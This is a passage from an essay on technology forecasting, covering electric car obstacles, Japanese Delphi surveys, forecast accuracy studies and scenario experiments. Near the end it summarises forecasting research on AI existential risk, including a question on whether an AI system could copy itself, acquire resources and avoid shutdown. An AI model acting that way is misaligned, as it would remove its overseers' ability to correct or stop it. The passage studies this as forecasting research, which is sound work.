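This is only a partial success for the framework, since the case is easy to classify correctly with hindsight. More importantly, one of the biggest obstacles was the light source, which is part of the machine. Early sources were far too weak, so the machines processed wafers too slowly to be worth using in a factory. A count of articles about masks and resists would have missed this obstacle. Electron-beam machines were also slow and could take up to ten hours to print one wafer. A planner should therefore list obstacles inside a new product as well as around it, even if the product is already on sale and performs best on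 the main measure.

EUV also makes "overtaking" harder to define, because chipmakers use it for the finest layers of a chip and older machines for many of the rest.

### Electric cars and the obstacles that mattered

The 2011 draft places electric cars in the slowest pattern, since they needed charging stations and petrol cars could still improve. In 2023 Diana discussed a different list of obstacles, which he took from an article by Grant Piper:

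- damage to the environment from lithium mining
- the cost of replacing batteries
- outdated electrical infrastructure
- battery fires
- battery disposal
- the fuels used to generate the electricity

Diana thought these might undermine accelerants such as subsidies and carmakers' promises to go fully electric.

Electric car sales have continued to grow. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* reports that more than 20 million were sold in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, and forecasts 23 million in 2026. These figures include plug-in hybrids. Cars that run only on batteries made up 65% of the 2025 total, or about 16% of all new cars.

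The differences between countries are more informative than the total. In 2025 electric cars accounted for about 97% of new cars in Norway, nearly 55% in China, just under 10% in the United States and less than 3% in Japan. Electric cars use the same kinds of battery everywhere, so lithium mining, fires and disposal can't explain much of a gap this wide. These problems may have slowed sales a little in every country, which the figures would not reveal. Countries do differ in the fuel they use for electricity, but China relies heavily on coal and still has one of the highest electric car shares in the world.

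Price explains much more. In China, 70% of the battery-only cars sold in 2025 were already cheaper than the average conventional car. Falling battery costs made this possible, and they are also relevant to Diana's point about replacement. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm BloombergNEF in which the average pack price was 92% below its 2010 level after inflation. At those averages, a 60-kilowatt-hour pack would have cost about $88,000 in 2010 and costs about $7,000 now. A driver would pay more than that for a replacement, but the cost is a much smaller obstacle than it was.

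The same survey found that the average pack price rose by 5% in 2026, only the second increase since 2010. Most of the increase came from batteries that store electricity for the grid, whose price jumped 23%, while car packs rose by 2% to $104 per kilowatt-hour, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). For a scenario about cars, the price of car packs is therefore a more valid marker than the average, which could lead a planner to conclude wrongly that the trend had turned against electric cars. BloombergNEF expects the average to fall again in 2027. Location also matters, because packs of all kinds cost $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China.

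Sales fell when governments withdrew subsidies, which is further evidence that price was still an obstacle. In New Zealand, sales fell by 70% in 2024 after a discount ended, and they levelled off in 2025 instead of recovering. Canadian sales fell by more than 30% in 2025, partly because a rebate programme had closed. In the United States, tax credits ended after September 2025, and the IEA reports that sales in the last quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier. The US figure exaggerates the lasting effect because some buyers had hurried to claim the credit, and sales in the first nine months were almost 15% higher than the year before.

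Charging was also an obstacle, as Adner and Kapoor expected, especially for people who cannot charge at home. The IEA partly attributes Japan's weak sales to a shortage of charging infrastructure and to the many people who live in apartments with little private parking. Japan also fits the other half of the framework, because its carmakers concentrated on conventional hybrids, which need no charger and made up about a third of new cars there. Elsewhere, the charging obstacle is shrinking quickly. Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026* reports more than seven million public charging points worldwide, nearly 1.8 million of them added in 2025.

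The wider electricity grid has mattered less so far. The IEA expects that, under current policies, electric vehicles will add only about 4% to world electricity demand by 2035, but more than 10% to Europe's. It also warns that faster chargers could strain the grid in some regions. An outdated grid therefore helps more in predicting future local delays than in explaining past sales.

Diana's list included battery replacement, an obstacle that has clearly eased, and the grid, which may become a bigger one. It left out the purchase price and mentioned charging only indirectly, if at all, though these two obstacles have the best evidence behind them. A planner could have found both by asking what a buyer in Norway has that a buyer in Japan lacks, rather than by listing everything wrong with electric cars.

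The draft's forecast of a slow transition has held up globally. Nissan began selling the Leaf at the end of 2010, and 15 years later three quarters of new cars were still not plug-in models. In the IEA's scenarios, the electric share of new cars reaches around 50% in 2035. But electric cars already outsell conventional ones in Norway and China, so a single worldwide date obscures differences of decades between countries.

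Published targets have had mixed effects on electric car sales too. European sales grew by more than 30% in 2025, after a year of stagnation, when stricter EU emissions standards took effect and carmakers responded with cheaper models. Britain's target was for zero-emission cars to make up 28% of new registrations that year, but battery-only cars reached 23%. Carmakers could miss the target and still comply, for example by borrowing credits from future years, so a planner would have needed to read the rules on credits before treating the target as a forecast.

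## How well dated technology forecasts have done

Diana's list of obstacles to electric cars is one case, and it takes many to find out whether experts can predict when a technology will arrive and what will delay it. Japan has collected thousands through a national Delphi survey, which it has run about every five years since 1971. In each survey, specialists give dates for hundreds of possible advances over the next 30 years. They answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again.

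The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over the surveys starting with the fifth, in 1991 and 1992. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, the fifth survey covered 1,149 topics, and 2,385 people completed both rounds. They gave a date for each topic and named the constraints, or obstacles, it faced. For example, they expected nursing robots that could bathe people to be in practical use by 2003, and working from home to spread through general office work by the same year.

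### What became of the Japanese forecasts

In 2009, panels of experts checked the topics from the first five surveys. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% had come about at least in part. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say in which year a technology arrived. The 70% figure therefore does not measure how accurate the predicted dates were.

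Partial successes also account for much of the figure. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the surveys 20 years after each one. By then, 28% of the first survey's topics had fully come about, but only 10% of the fifth's. This drop may reflect changes in the topics rather than worse forecasting. Almost a quarter of the first survey's topics had near-term dates, compared with less than 2% of the fifth's. Later surveys also had a larger share of topics about how far a technology would spread, which judges often scored as partial because spread is hard to assess.

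An earlier check comes closer to testing timing. In 1996, experts assessed the first two surveys, and NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) sorts the results by the date the original respondents gave. The table shows the results for the 644 topics of the first survey.

| Date the experts gave | Topics | Fully realised by 1996 | At least partly realised by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
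| By 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

The experts were good at predicting the order in which advances would come. All the topics had the same 25 years to come about, and those with earlier forecast dates did so far more often. The experts' doubts were also informative. For each of 72 topics, at least 30% of respondents thought the advance would never happen, and 81% of those topics had not come about.

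The forecast dates look too early, at least for complete success. Each is the median of the experts' answers, so if the group had judged well, about half the topics should have come about by their dates. By 1996 the dates had passed for 560 topics, in most cases by more than five years, yet only about 26% had fully come about. Counting partial successes raises this to 64%. The second survey gives almost the same figures, 22% and 63%. Whether the experts were too optimistic about timing therefore depends largely on whether partial successes count.

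Experts kept pushing some forecast dates back. In 1977 experts expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body. The 1992 survey gave 2007 or 2011, and in the ninth survey experts expected a suitable drug by 2023 and its general clinical use by 2032. In just over 30 years, the expected date had moved about 30 years later.

Other forecasts gave dates that were much too late. Respondents to the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015, but scientists announced that they had done so with Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the respondents filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of Delphi surveys, because reporting the median can hide a minority who foresee a breakthrough. In the fifth survey, the life scientists expected 46 topics to come about after 2010, but the panels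 judged that 29 of them had at least partly done so by the end of 2009.

Asking people twice can make this uncertainty less visible, but it does not remove it. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of the tenth survey moved the median date for about a fifth of topics, usually two or three years later. For about half the topics, the range of answers shrank to around five years. Such a range measures how closely the experts agree, so a planner should not treat it as a margin of error. The experts could all be wrong together, as the dates for cancer show.

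The Institute for Future Engineering's more recent *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys, including topics from the fifth that earlier panels had judged unrealised. Reviewers looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then consulted experts about unclear cases. The results were similar to the earlier ones, with about 70% of the topics realised, again including partial successes.

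### Did the experts name the right obstacles?

When a topic had not come about, the panels recorded why. Technical problems were the most common reason overall and contributed to more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health care. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction and space. Rival technologies were a more common reason in computing and communications than elsewhere. For instance, experts in the fifth survey expected a worldwide ISDN (digital telephone standard) network by 2004, but other technology made it unnecessary.

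The 1992 respondents had also named technology most often. Technological constraints came up for 83% of topics, cost for 32%, and capital, including research funding, for 16%. This is weak evidence that experts can identify the obstacles that matter, because experts who name technology for nearly every topic will seem right whenever a topic fails for technical reasons, but will also have named it for most of the topics that succeeded.

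A fair test would compare the constraints experts named for each topic with that topic's outcome. It would show whether topics with a cost warning were more likely to fail because of cost than topics without one, and how often topics failed for a reason few people had mentioned. Yokoo breaks down the reasons for failure by field but does not compare them with the constraints experts had named. The 70% success rate therefore does not directly support the use of lists of obstacles.

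The energy topics show why they might do badly on the test. Experts answered the second survey soon after the oil crisis of the 1970s, when many people wanted alternatives to petroleum. Oil prices later settled, and cost became an important reason why technologies such as turning coal into liquid fuel did not reach practical use. A list of the technical problems in making the fuel would have missed this obstacle, because it depended on the price of oil. Adner and Kapoor found the same kind of obstacle in chipmaking, where improvements in old machines delayed new ones.

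Some failures also show that an obstacle to one design need not be an obstacle to the goal. From 1987 the surveys included a topic on large amorphous silicon solar cells with more than 20% efficiency, which the survey panels marked as unrealised in 2009. The ninth survey then covered cheap, efficient, thin-film solar cells without specifying a material. A planner who cares about cheap solar power should follow the broader topic, or the list of obstacles will be full of ones that engineers can avoid by changing the design.

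### When the date has to be right

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a sample of 300 forecasts to test whether nine characteristics of a forecast were related to its accuracy. It counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event happened between 2014 and 2026.

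By this standard, about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The long-term forecasts did worse even though the rule gave them more room for error. On this record, a forecast that a technology will arrive in "ten years, give or take three" is more likely to be wrong than right.

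Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts did best on dates, while expert forecasts had the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues therefore conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The errors were as likely to be early as late, so a planner can't correct such forecasts by adding a few years to each one, although doing so would have improved the Japanese dates for complete success.

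Mullins, one of the co-authors, repeated the exercise in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) for forecasts at least ten years ahead, and included subjects such as population and the economy. Under the same 30% rule, forecasts that extended a quantitative trend succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts from experts succeeded 16% of the time.

The trend forecasts' clear lead may not be due to their method, because the forecasts came from too few documents to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the subject and the authors. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from one RAND study that Gordon and Helmer published in 1964, two years before they developed cross-impact analysis. The trend forecasts came from only three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. Mullins also found that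 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 14% of the long-term forecasts in the earlier study, so success rates depend heavily on which documents are chosen.

### Why computing has been easier to forecast

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Some of these forecasts were accurate, such as the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Others were wrong, such as human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

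Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from a range of fields to score each forecast on the list using a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least the second-highest grade. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field.

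Albright's explanation is that computing and communications already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, while human hibernation had no comparable trend. Cheaper computers also made further innovation cheaper. A forecaster who noticed this could expect many uses for computers without knowing which engineering problems people would have to solve.

The same list shows that experts' confidence can be misleading. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but concludes that they expected about that many to come true. If so, they expected five to ten forecasts to fail, and about 55 did.

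Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern in military technology. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each one for accuracy from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti don't think the reasons for the gap are obvious, but Albright's explanation would fit.

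The 0.76 score and the 14% success rate for long-term forecasts are not directly comparable because they use different definitions of success. Kott and Perconti gave full marks to any technology that was ready by 2020, on sale, or in at least experimental use anywhere in the world. If a guided mortar round predicted in 1996 for 2020 had arrived in 2005, the forecast would pass their test. It would fail the 30% rule, which would require the round to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. The military study is therefore better evidence of how well forecasters predict what will exist by a distant date than of how well they predict the year it will appear. It also measures only whether a capability exists, not whether it has been deployed operationally.

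### Vague wording, missing failures and generous judges

All these percentages depend on the scorers' decisions, many of which were needed because the forecasts were vaguely worded. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in operation between 1971 and 1991. The forecast may have come true on time if "wide access" means thousands of users, but it was decades too early if it means billions. Scorers have to choose a meaning after they know what happened, and they can easily choose one that makes the forecast look good.

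The Japanese panels were sometimes generous in judging whether forecasts had come true. They decided that space tourism around the Earth had partly come about by the end of 2009, which is reasonable, as a few people had paid to go into orbit. But they gave the same verdict on AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, and on human efforts bringing the Earth's heat budget into balance, although the planet was still warming. Yokoo lists the AI and heat budget topics among those that arrived more than five years early.

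Kott and Perconti's study shows how much results can depend on the scoring rule. The forecasts scored 0.76 on average, 81% scored at least half marks, and 89% pointed to a direction of research that still looked promising. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifications such as "if research makes enough progress" and scored the rest as a firm prediction. This makes the forecasts easier to score, but it may be unfair to forecasters who were careful about uncertainty, and it discards the conditions that a planner would want to list as obstacles.

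People are more likely to remember some forecasts than others. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 50-year-old predictions, but ordinary forecasts that failed rarely get such attention. Even careful studies leave some forecasts out of their results. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess. The Japanese surveys are more valuable here because each one has a complete list of topics, written before anyone knew the outcome.

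Even a complete list of predictions omits developments that nobody thought to predict. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, a study of how the Japanese surveys have treated AI, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all the topics for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". They found 14 matching topics in the 1992 survey, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. The organisers had dropped the term just as the latest AI boom was beginning, though some topics may have described AI in other words. A survey's success rate doesn't account for developments that the survey left out. Kott and Perconti likewise did not count the important military technologies that their sources had missed.

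Scores also need a baseline, because some forecasts are easy. Kott and Perconti describe a small study that had one. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill. Most long-range forecasts have no such comparison. Fye and colleagues compared their results with random guesses, as did Mullins, but Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the Mullins study, did not find those comparisons convincing.

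It also warns against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, which treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. If someone predicted that cars would average 27 miles per gallon in 2000, and they reached 26.9 and stayed there, the study would count the forecast as a failure even though it was almost exactly right.

### Putting error bars on a trend

If measured trends are the best guide to dates, a planner needs to know how far to trust them. One method starts by treating a technology's price as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the price changes by an average amount plus a random shock. The planner estimates the average from *m* past yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then

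*K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate from year to year. The second comes from the estimate of the average. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the forecast drifts further from the truth every year, so this part of the error grows faster than the first and matters most when the planner has little data.

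Suppose again that an hour of robot help gets 10% cheaper each year. The home-care agency has 20 years of price changes, and *K* is 0.1, so a typical year's change differs from the average by about ten percentage points. The best estimate for the price in ten years is 35% of today's, with about a two-thirds chance that it will be between 24% and 51%. With only five years of data, that range would widen to between 20% and 60%. In practice it would be a little wider still, because the agency would also be less sure of *K*.

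The agency can turn this into a range of dates. The price has a 16% chance of being below half today's level after 4.4 years, a 50% chance after 6.6 years, and an 84% chance after 10.3 years. The late date is 3.7 years from the central one and the early date is 2.2 years from it, so a planner who reports only the central date leaves out a possible delay that is longer than the possible early arrival.

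A slow trend gives a much weaker forecast. If the price fell by only 2% a year with shocks of the same size, the central estimate of the time to halve it would be 34 years. But the chance that the price had halved would never rise above about 82%, however far ahead the agency looked, because 20 years of such noisy data can't rule out a flat or rising underlying trend. Trends help date technologies only when they are strong compared with their noise, as they were in computing.

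The agency can also use the calculation to set a threshold for when a trend might have broken. With these figures, the price would rise by 5% or more in about one year in 15, so a single rise of that size would be weak evidence of a new obstacle. Several such rises in a row would be much stronger evidence, unless bad years tend to cluster, in which case the formula makes the range too narrow.

### Trends for dates, obstacles for doubts

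Planners have fairly good reason to use quantitative markers, but not as good as the success rates suggest. Forecasters can use a trend only where someone has measured one, and those subjects may be easier to predict by any method. Experts often have to answer questions without data, as AI researchers largely do when surveys ask them for the date of human-level AI.

The agency can therefore use a price trend to estimate when robots will cost less than carers, but it has no similar trend for estimating when the public insurer will agree to pay for them, so it needs the judgement of people who know the insurer. Based on the Japanese evidence, it can put some trust in their view of whether the insurer will agree and whether that will happen before or after other changes, but much less in the year they name. If a sizeable minority of them think the insurer will never agree, the agency should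 take that seriously.

A list of obstacles can also include events that would change the price but that the formula can't predict, such as a battery shortage or a new safety law. The formula is reliable only if the future resembles the past, and the agency would see the effect of such an event only after the price had left its expected range. The agency could keep the trend as its main estimate and move the date only for an obstacle that measurably affects the price or blocks the scenario outright. If it added a delay for every possible obstacle, it would probably count some of them twice.

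## Experiments on whether scenarios and markers improve forecasts

Where the home-care agency has no measured trend, it has to rely on people's judgement, which a list of accelerants and obstacles can distort as well as inform. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found an example of such distortion while studying political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked them to imagine various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop.

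Before the exercise, the probabilities that experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in a post for Econlib (2006) that the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% afterwards. Experts also gave higher probabilities than before to events that did not happen.

Tetlock attributes the error to the way people respond to detail. "Canada breaks up" is vague, but people can easily picture Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario and Alberta moving closer to the United States. Each story seems plausible, and the more stories people explore, the harder they find it to keep the alternatives in mind. They raise the probability of each new story without lowering the probabilities of the others.

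According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for specialists than for other well-informed people, for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and for more detailed scenarios. It was also larger for "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded, self-critical thinkers, than for "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes are usually the better forecasters. When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate.

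### How a list can move a date

Suppose the agency starts with probabilities of 30% for care robots, 40% for recruitment abroad and 30% for care by families. After a day of vivid discussion, its managers raise them to 52%, 58% and 48%, which add up to 158%. The training centre makes financial sense only if the probability of care robots is below 50%, so at 52% the agency would stop the project. Dividing all three by 1.58 lowers the probability of robots to 33%, and the project could go ahead. But rescaling fully corrects the error only if all three probabilities rose by the same proportion, which is unlikely if the managers spent most of the day on robots.

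A list of accelerants splits one outcome, early arrival, into several stories, much as Tetlock's exercise did with the break-up of Canada. A planner might give cheap care robots a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, then think of five accelerants and give each a 10% chance of bringing them by then. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. The calculation is the same whether the planner has discovered real routes to early arrival or only five stories that are easy to imagine.

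Listing obstacles could produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If five independent obstacles must all clear by 2030 and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the scenario has a 59% chance. If picturing each failure in detail makes a planner lower those chances to 80%, the scenario's chance falls to 33%.

Tetlock's exercises did not test this second error, and some evidence suggests that people can think about obstacles without changing their predicted dates. In the experiments in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), participants described what might go wrong with a task but disregarded it when predicting when they would finish. A later article, *Backward planning*, points out that people plan for success, so the scenarios they imagine cover a few central steps and omit the rest. These experiments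 concern people's own tasks, so a robot manufacturer may ignore a list of obstacles to its own launch date, while an outside planner may give the same list too much weight.

### Randomised training and long-range decisions

The largest randomised test found a benefit. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. In the first year, they scored forecasts on 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012.

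People with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome and runs here from 0 (perfect) to 2. Among people who worked alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, scenario training made no difference (the average was 0.40 with or without it), while probability training lowered the score to 0.36.

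It is unclear which part of the scenario training helped. It taught people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, two of the errors Tetlock had found. The warnings may account for much of the improvement. The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, which is a short time for someone planning a training centre.

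For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops in which executives, officials and other experts judged real proposals for American highways, railways and ports on a 30-year horizon. Each expert first gave an opinion, then read and discussed one randomly assigned scenario, and later in the day saw how the proposals fared in all the scenarios.

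After seeing all the scenarios, experts changed 55% of their 343 judgements in the first workshop and nearly 70% of 285 in the second. Their average confidence hardly changed (0.811 before and 0.814 after in the second workshop). Experts favoured a proposal more if it was useful in the scenario they had read, and less if it wasn't. They also came to prefer more flexible forms of investment.

Because Phadnis and colleagues assigned the scenarios at random, the changes in experts' opinions depended partly on chance. If timing judgements behave the same way, a manager who happens to read the fast scenario will probably predict an earlier date without having learned anything about robots. The workshops had no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone present, so a day of discussion without scenarios might also have changed some opinions. The researchers could not tell whether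 the new opinions were better, because the investments had decades to run.

Earlier experiments on confidence had conflicting results. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Schoemaker, in which business students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, and a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, in which psychology students became more confident than a control group. The business students knew their topics better, and their experiment had no control group. Either difference might explain the conflict.

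### When scenarios made forecasts worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. Some students also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. The researchers had generated all the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

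Students without scenarios missed this figure by an average of 16.9 units. Those with mild scenarios missed it by 24.3, and those with strong ones by 23.4, so scenarios raised the error by roughly 40%. Forecasting software missed it by 10.7. The scenarios also didn't reduce students' overconfidence about how much demand could vary.

Goodwin and colleagues think that students paid most attention to the scenario that matched the latest demand figure. If demand had just been above average, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain it, so students gave more weight to what was really noise. Similarly, a planner with a fast scenario in mind could mistake one high marker reading, such as a single month of strong robot sales, for the start of a trend.

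The experiment was a harsh test of scenarios, though, because its stories, unlike well-chosen markers, contained no information about future demand. A perfect forecaster would have ignored them. The results show that people can find it hard to ignore a story that fits the latest data, but they don't show that a useful story would make forecasts worse.

Showing people both extremes may not fix this. In two other experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast demand and a stock index, assuming that a given scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts than those who had seen only one. Reading a slow scenario for robot adoption might therefore lead people to give an earlier date under the fast scenario, even if the chance of rapid adoption stays the same.

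Scenarios have done better in studies of decisions. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented in another way. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation who had imagined several futures were better at abandoning a strategy that had stopped working.

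Together, the experiments support using scenarios to find flexible options more than using them to set probabilities. This partly supports the Oxford planners' practice of keeping probabilities out of their scenarios. An agency that needs a date could still write scenarios to find its markers, then ask people who did not help write the scenarios to estimate the probabilities.

### People who update too little

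Even a well-chosen marker helps only if people change their minds when it appears. Tetlock measured how much experts revised their beliefs after an event, as a share of the revision Bayes' theorem required given their own earlier estimates. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs made 80% of the required revision when a forecast turned out right but 19% when it turned out wrong, while foxes made about the same share in both cases (60% and 59%).

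In the earlier example, the marker was whether a manufacturer would begin home trials of care robots by the end of 2028. A manager who gives the fast scenario a 60% probability should raise it to 75% if the trials begin and lower it to 33% if they don't. A manager who updated like Tetlock's hedgehogs would raise it to 72% but lower it only to 55%. Over several markers, such a manager could become steadily more certain of the fast scenario even if half the evidence was against it.

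One excuse Tetlock collected was that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong. This excuse is a particular problem for a method meant to judge timing, because a missed deadline is often the only evidence against a fast scenario. The agency could ask its managers to write down both revised probabilities before the deadline, so that they have a figure to keep to if the trials don't appear.

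### Conditional trees

According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, Tetlock and Peter Scoblic have proposed combining scenarios with forecasting by writing clusters of early questions whose answers would indicate which future is emerging. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a post about a joint paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a five-step procedure based on a similar idea. Neither is an experiment, and with either one planners must still work out which of many possible questions are worth asking.

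McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of choosing markers in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100. The interviewees then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate considerably, usually for several dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.

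Each branch of the resulting tree shows how the final probability changes if an event happens. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's belief on average. A question scores low if it is about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that would change nobody's mind. The researchers also expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is roughly the share of uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer would remove.

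The home trials example shows how to calculate such a share. A simple measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the outcome's probability. It is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. The fast scenario has a 30% probability, so its uncertainty starts at 0.21. It would become 0.249 if the trials began and 0.109 if they didn't. Weighted by the 52% and 48% chances of those results, the average is 0.182, so the marker would remove about 13% of the uncertainty on average. If the trials did begin, the planner would become less certain, because the scenario's probability would rise to 46%, which is closer to 50%.

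The AI questions scored much lower. The best was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response by 2050. Its answer would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty on average. The best question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away people's access to important parts of life on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

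For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues scored the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. The best scored 0.28%. Among questions for 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

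The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because people often forecast an event for its own sake and not as a sign of something later. The estimates are also fragile, because only eight people made them, spending no more than a minute on each and judging tiny probabilities decades ahead. Above all, the scores measure how much people think they would change their minds. Tetlock's hedgehogs changed theirs far less than their own estimates implied, and the first chance to check whether these forecasters do the same is in 2030.

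A conditional tree of this kind is used to forecast whether something will happen by 2100, but a planner usually wants to know when. Metaculus has a format better suited to timing, in which forecasters give one range of dates for a later event if an earlier one happens and another if it doesn't. In one example, they forecast when people will reach Mars depending on whether SpaceX reaches orbit. If the two ranges are almost the same, the earlier event is a poor marker of timing.

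### A disagreement that one answer would barely reduce

The Institute also looked for markers that could settle disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

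The participants discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best short-term questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20.

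As explained earlier, each group should expect its own estimate to stay the same on average. So if a group expects the gap between the estimates to narrow, it must expect the other group to be surprised. A question can lead a group to expect this only if the two groups give different probabilities for the answer or would react to it differently. Few events before 2030 would surprise either group enough to change its view of the whole century.

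The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered more kinds of harm than the first, including very low wellbeing, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, part of the dispute seems to be about timing. A marker of how fast AI is changing the world might therefore divide the groups better than a marker of whether AI can be dangerous at all.

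### AI milestones that came early

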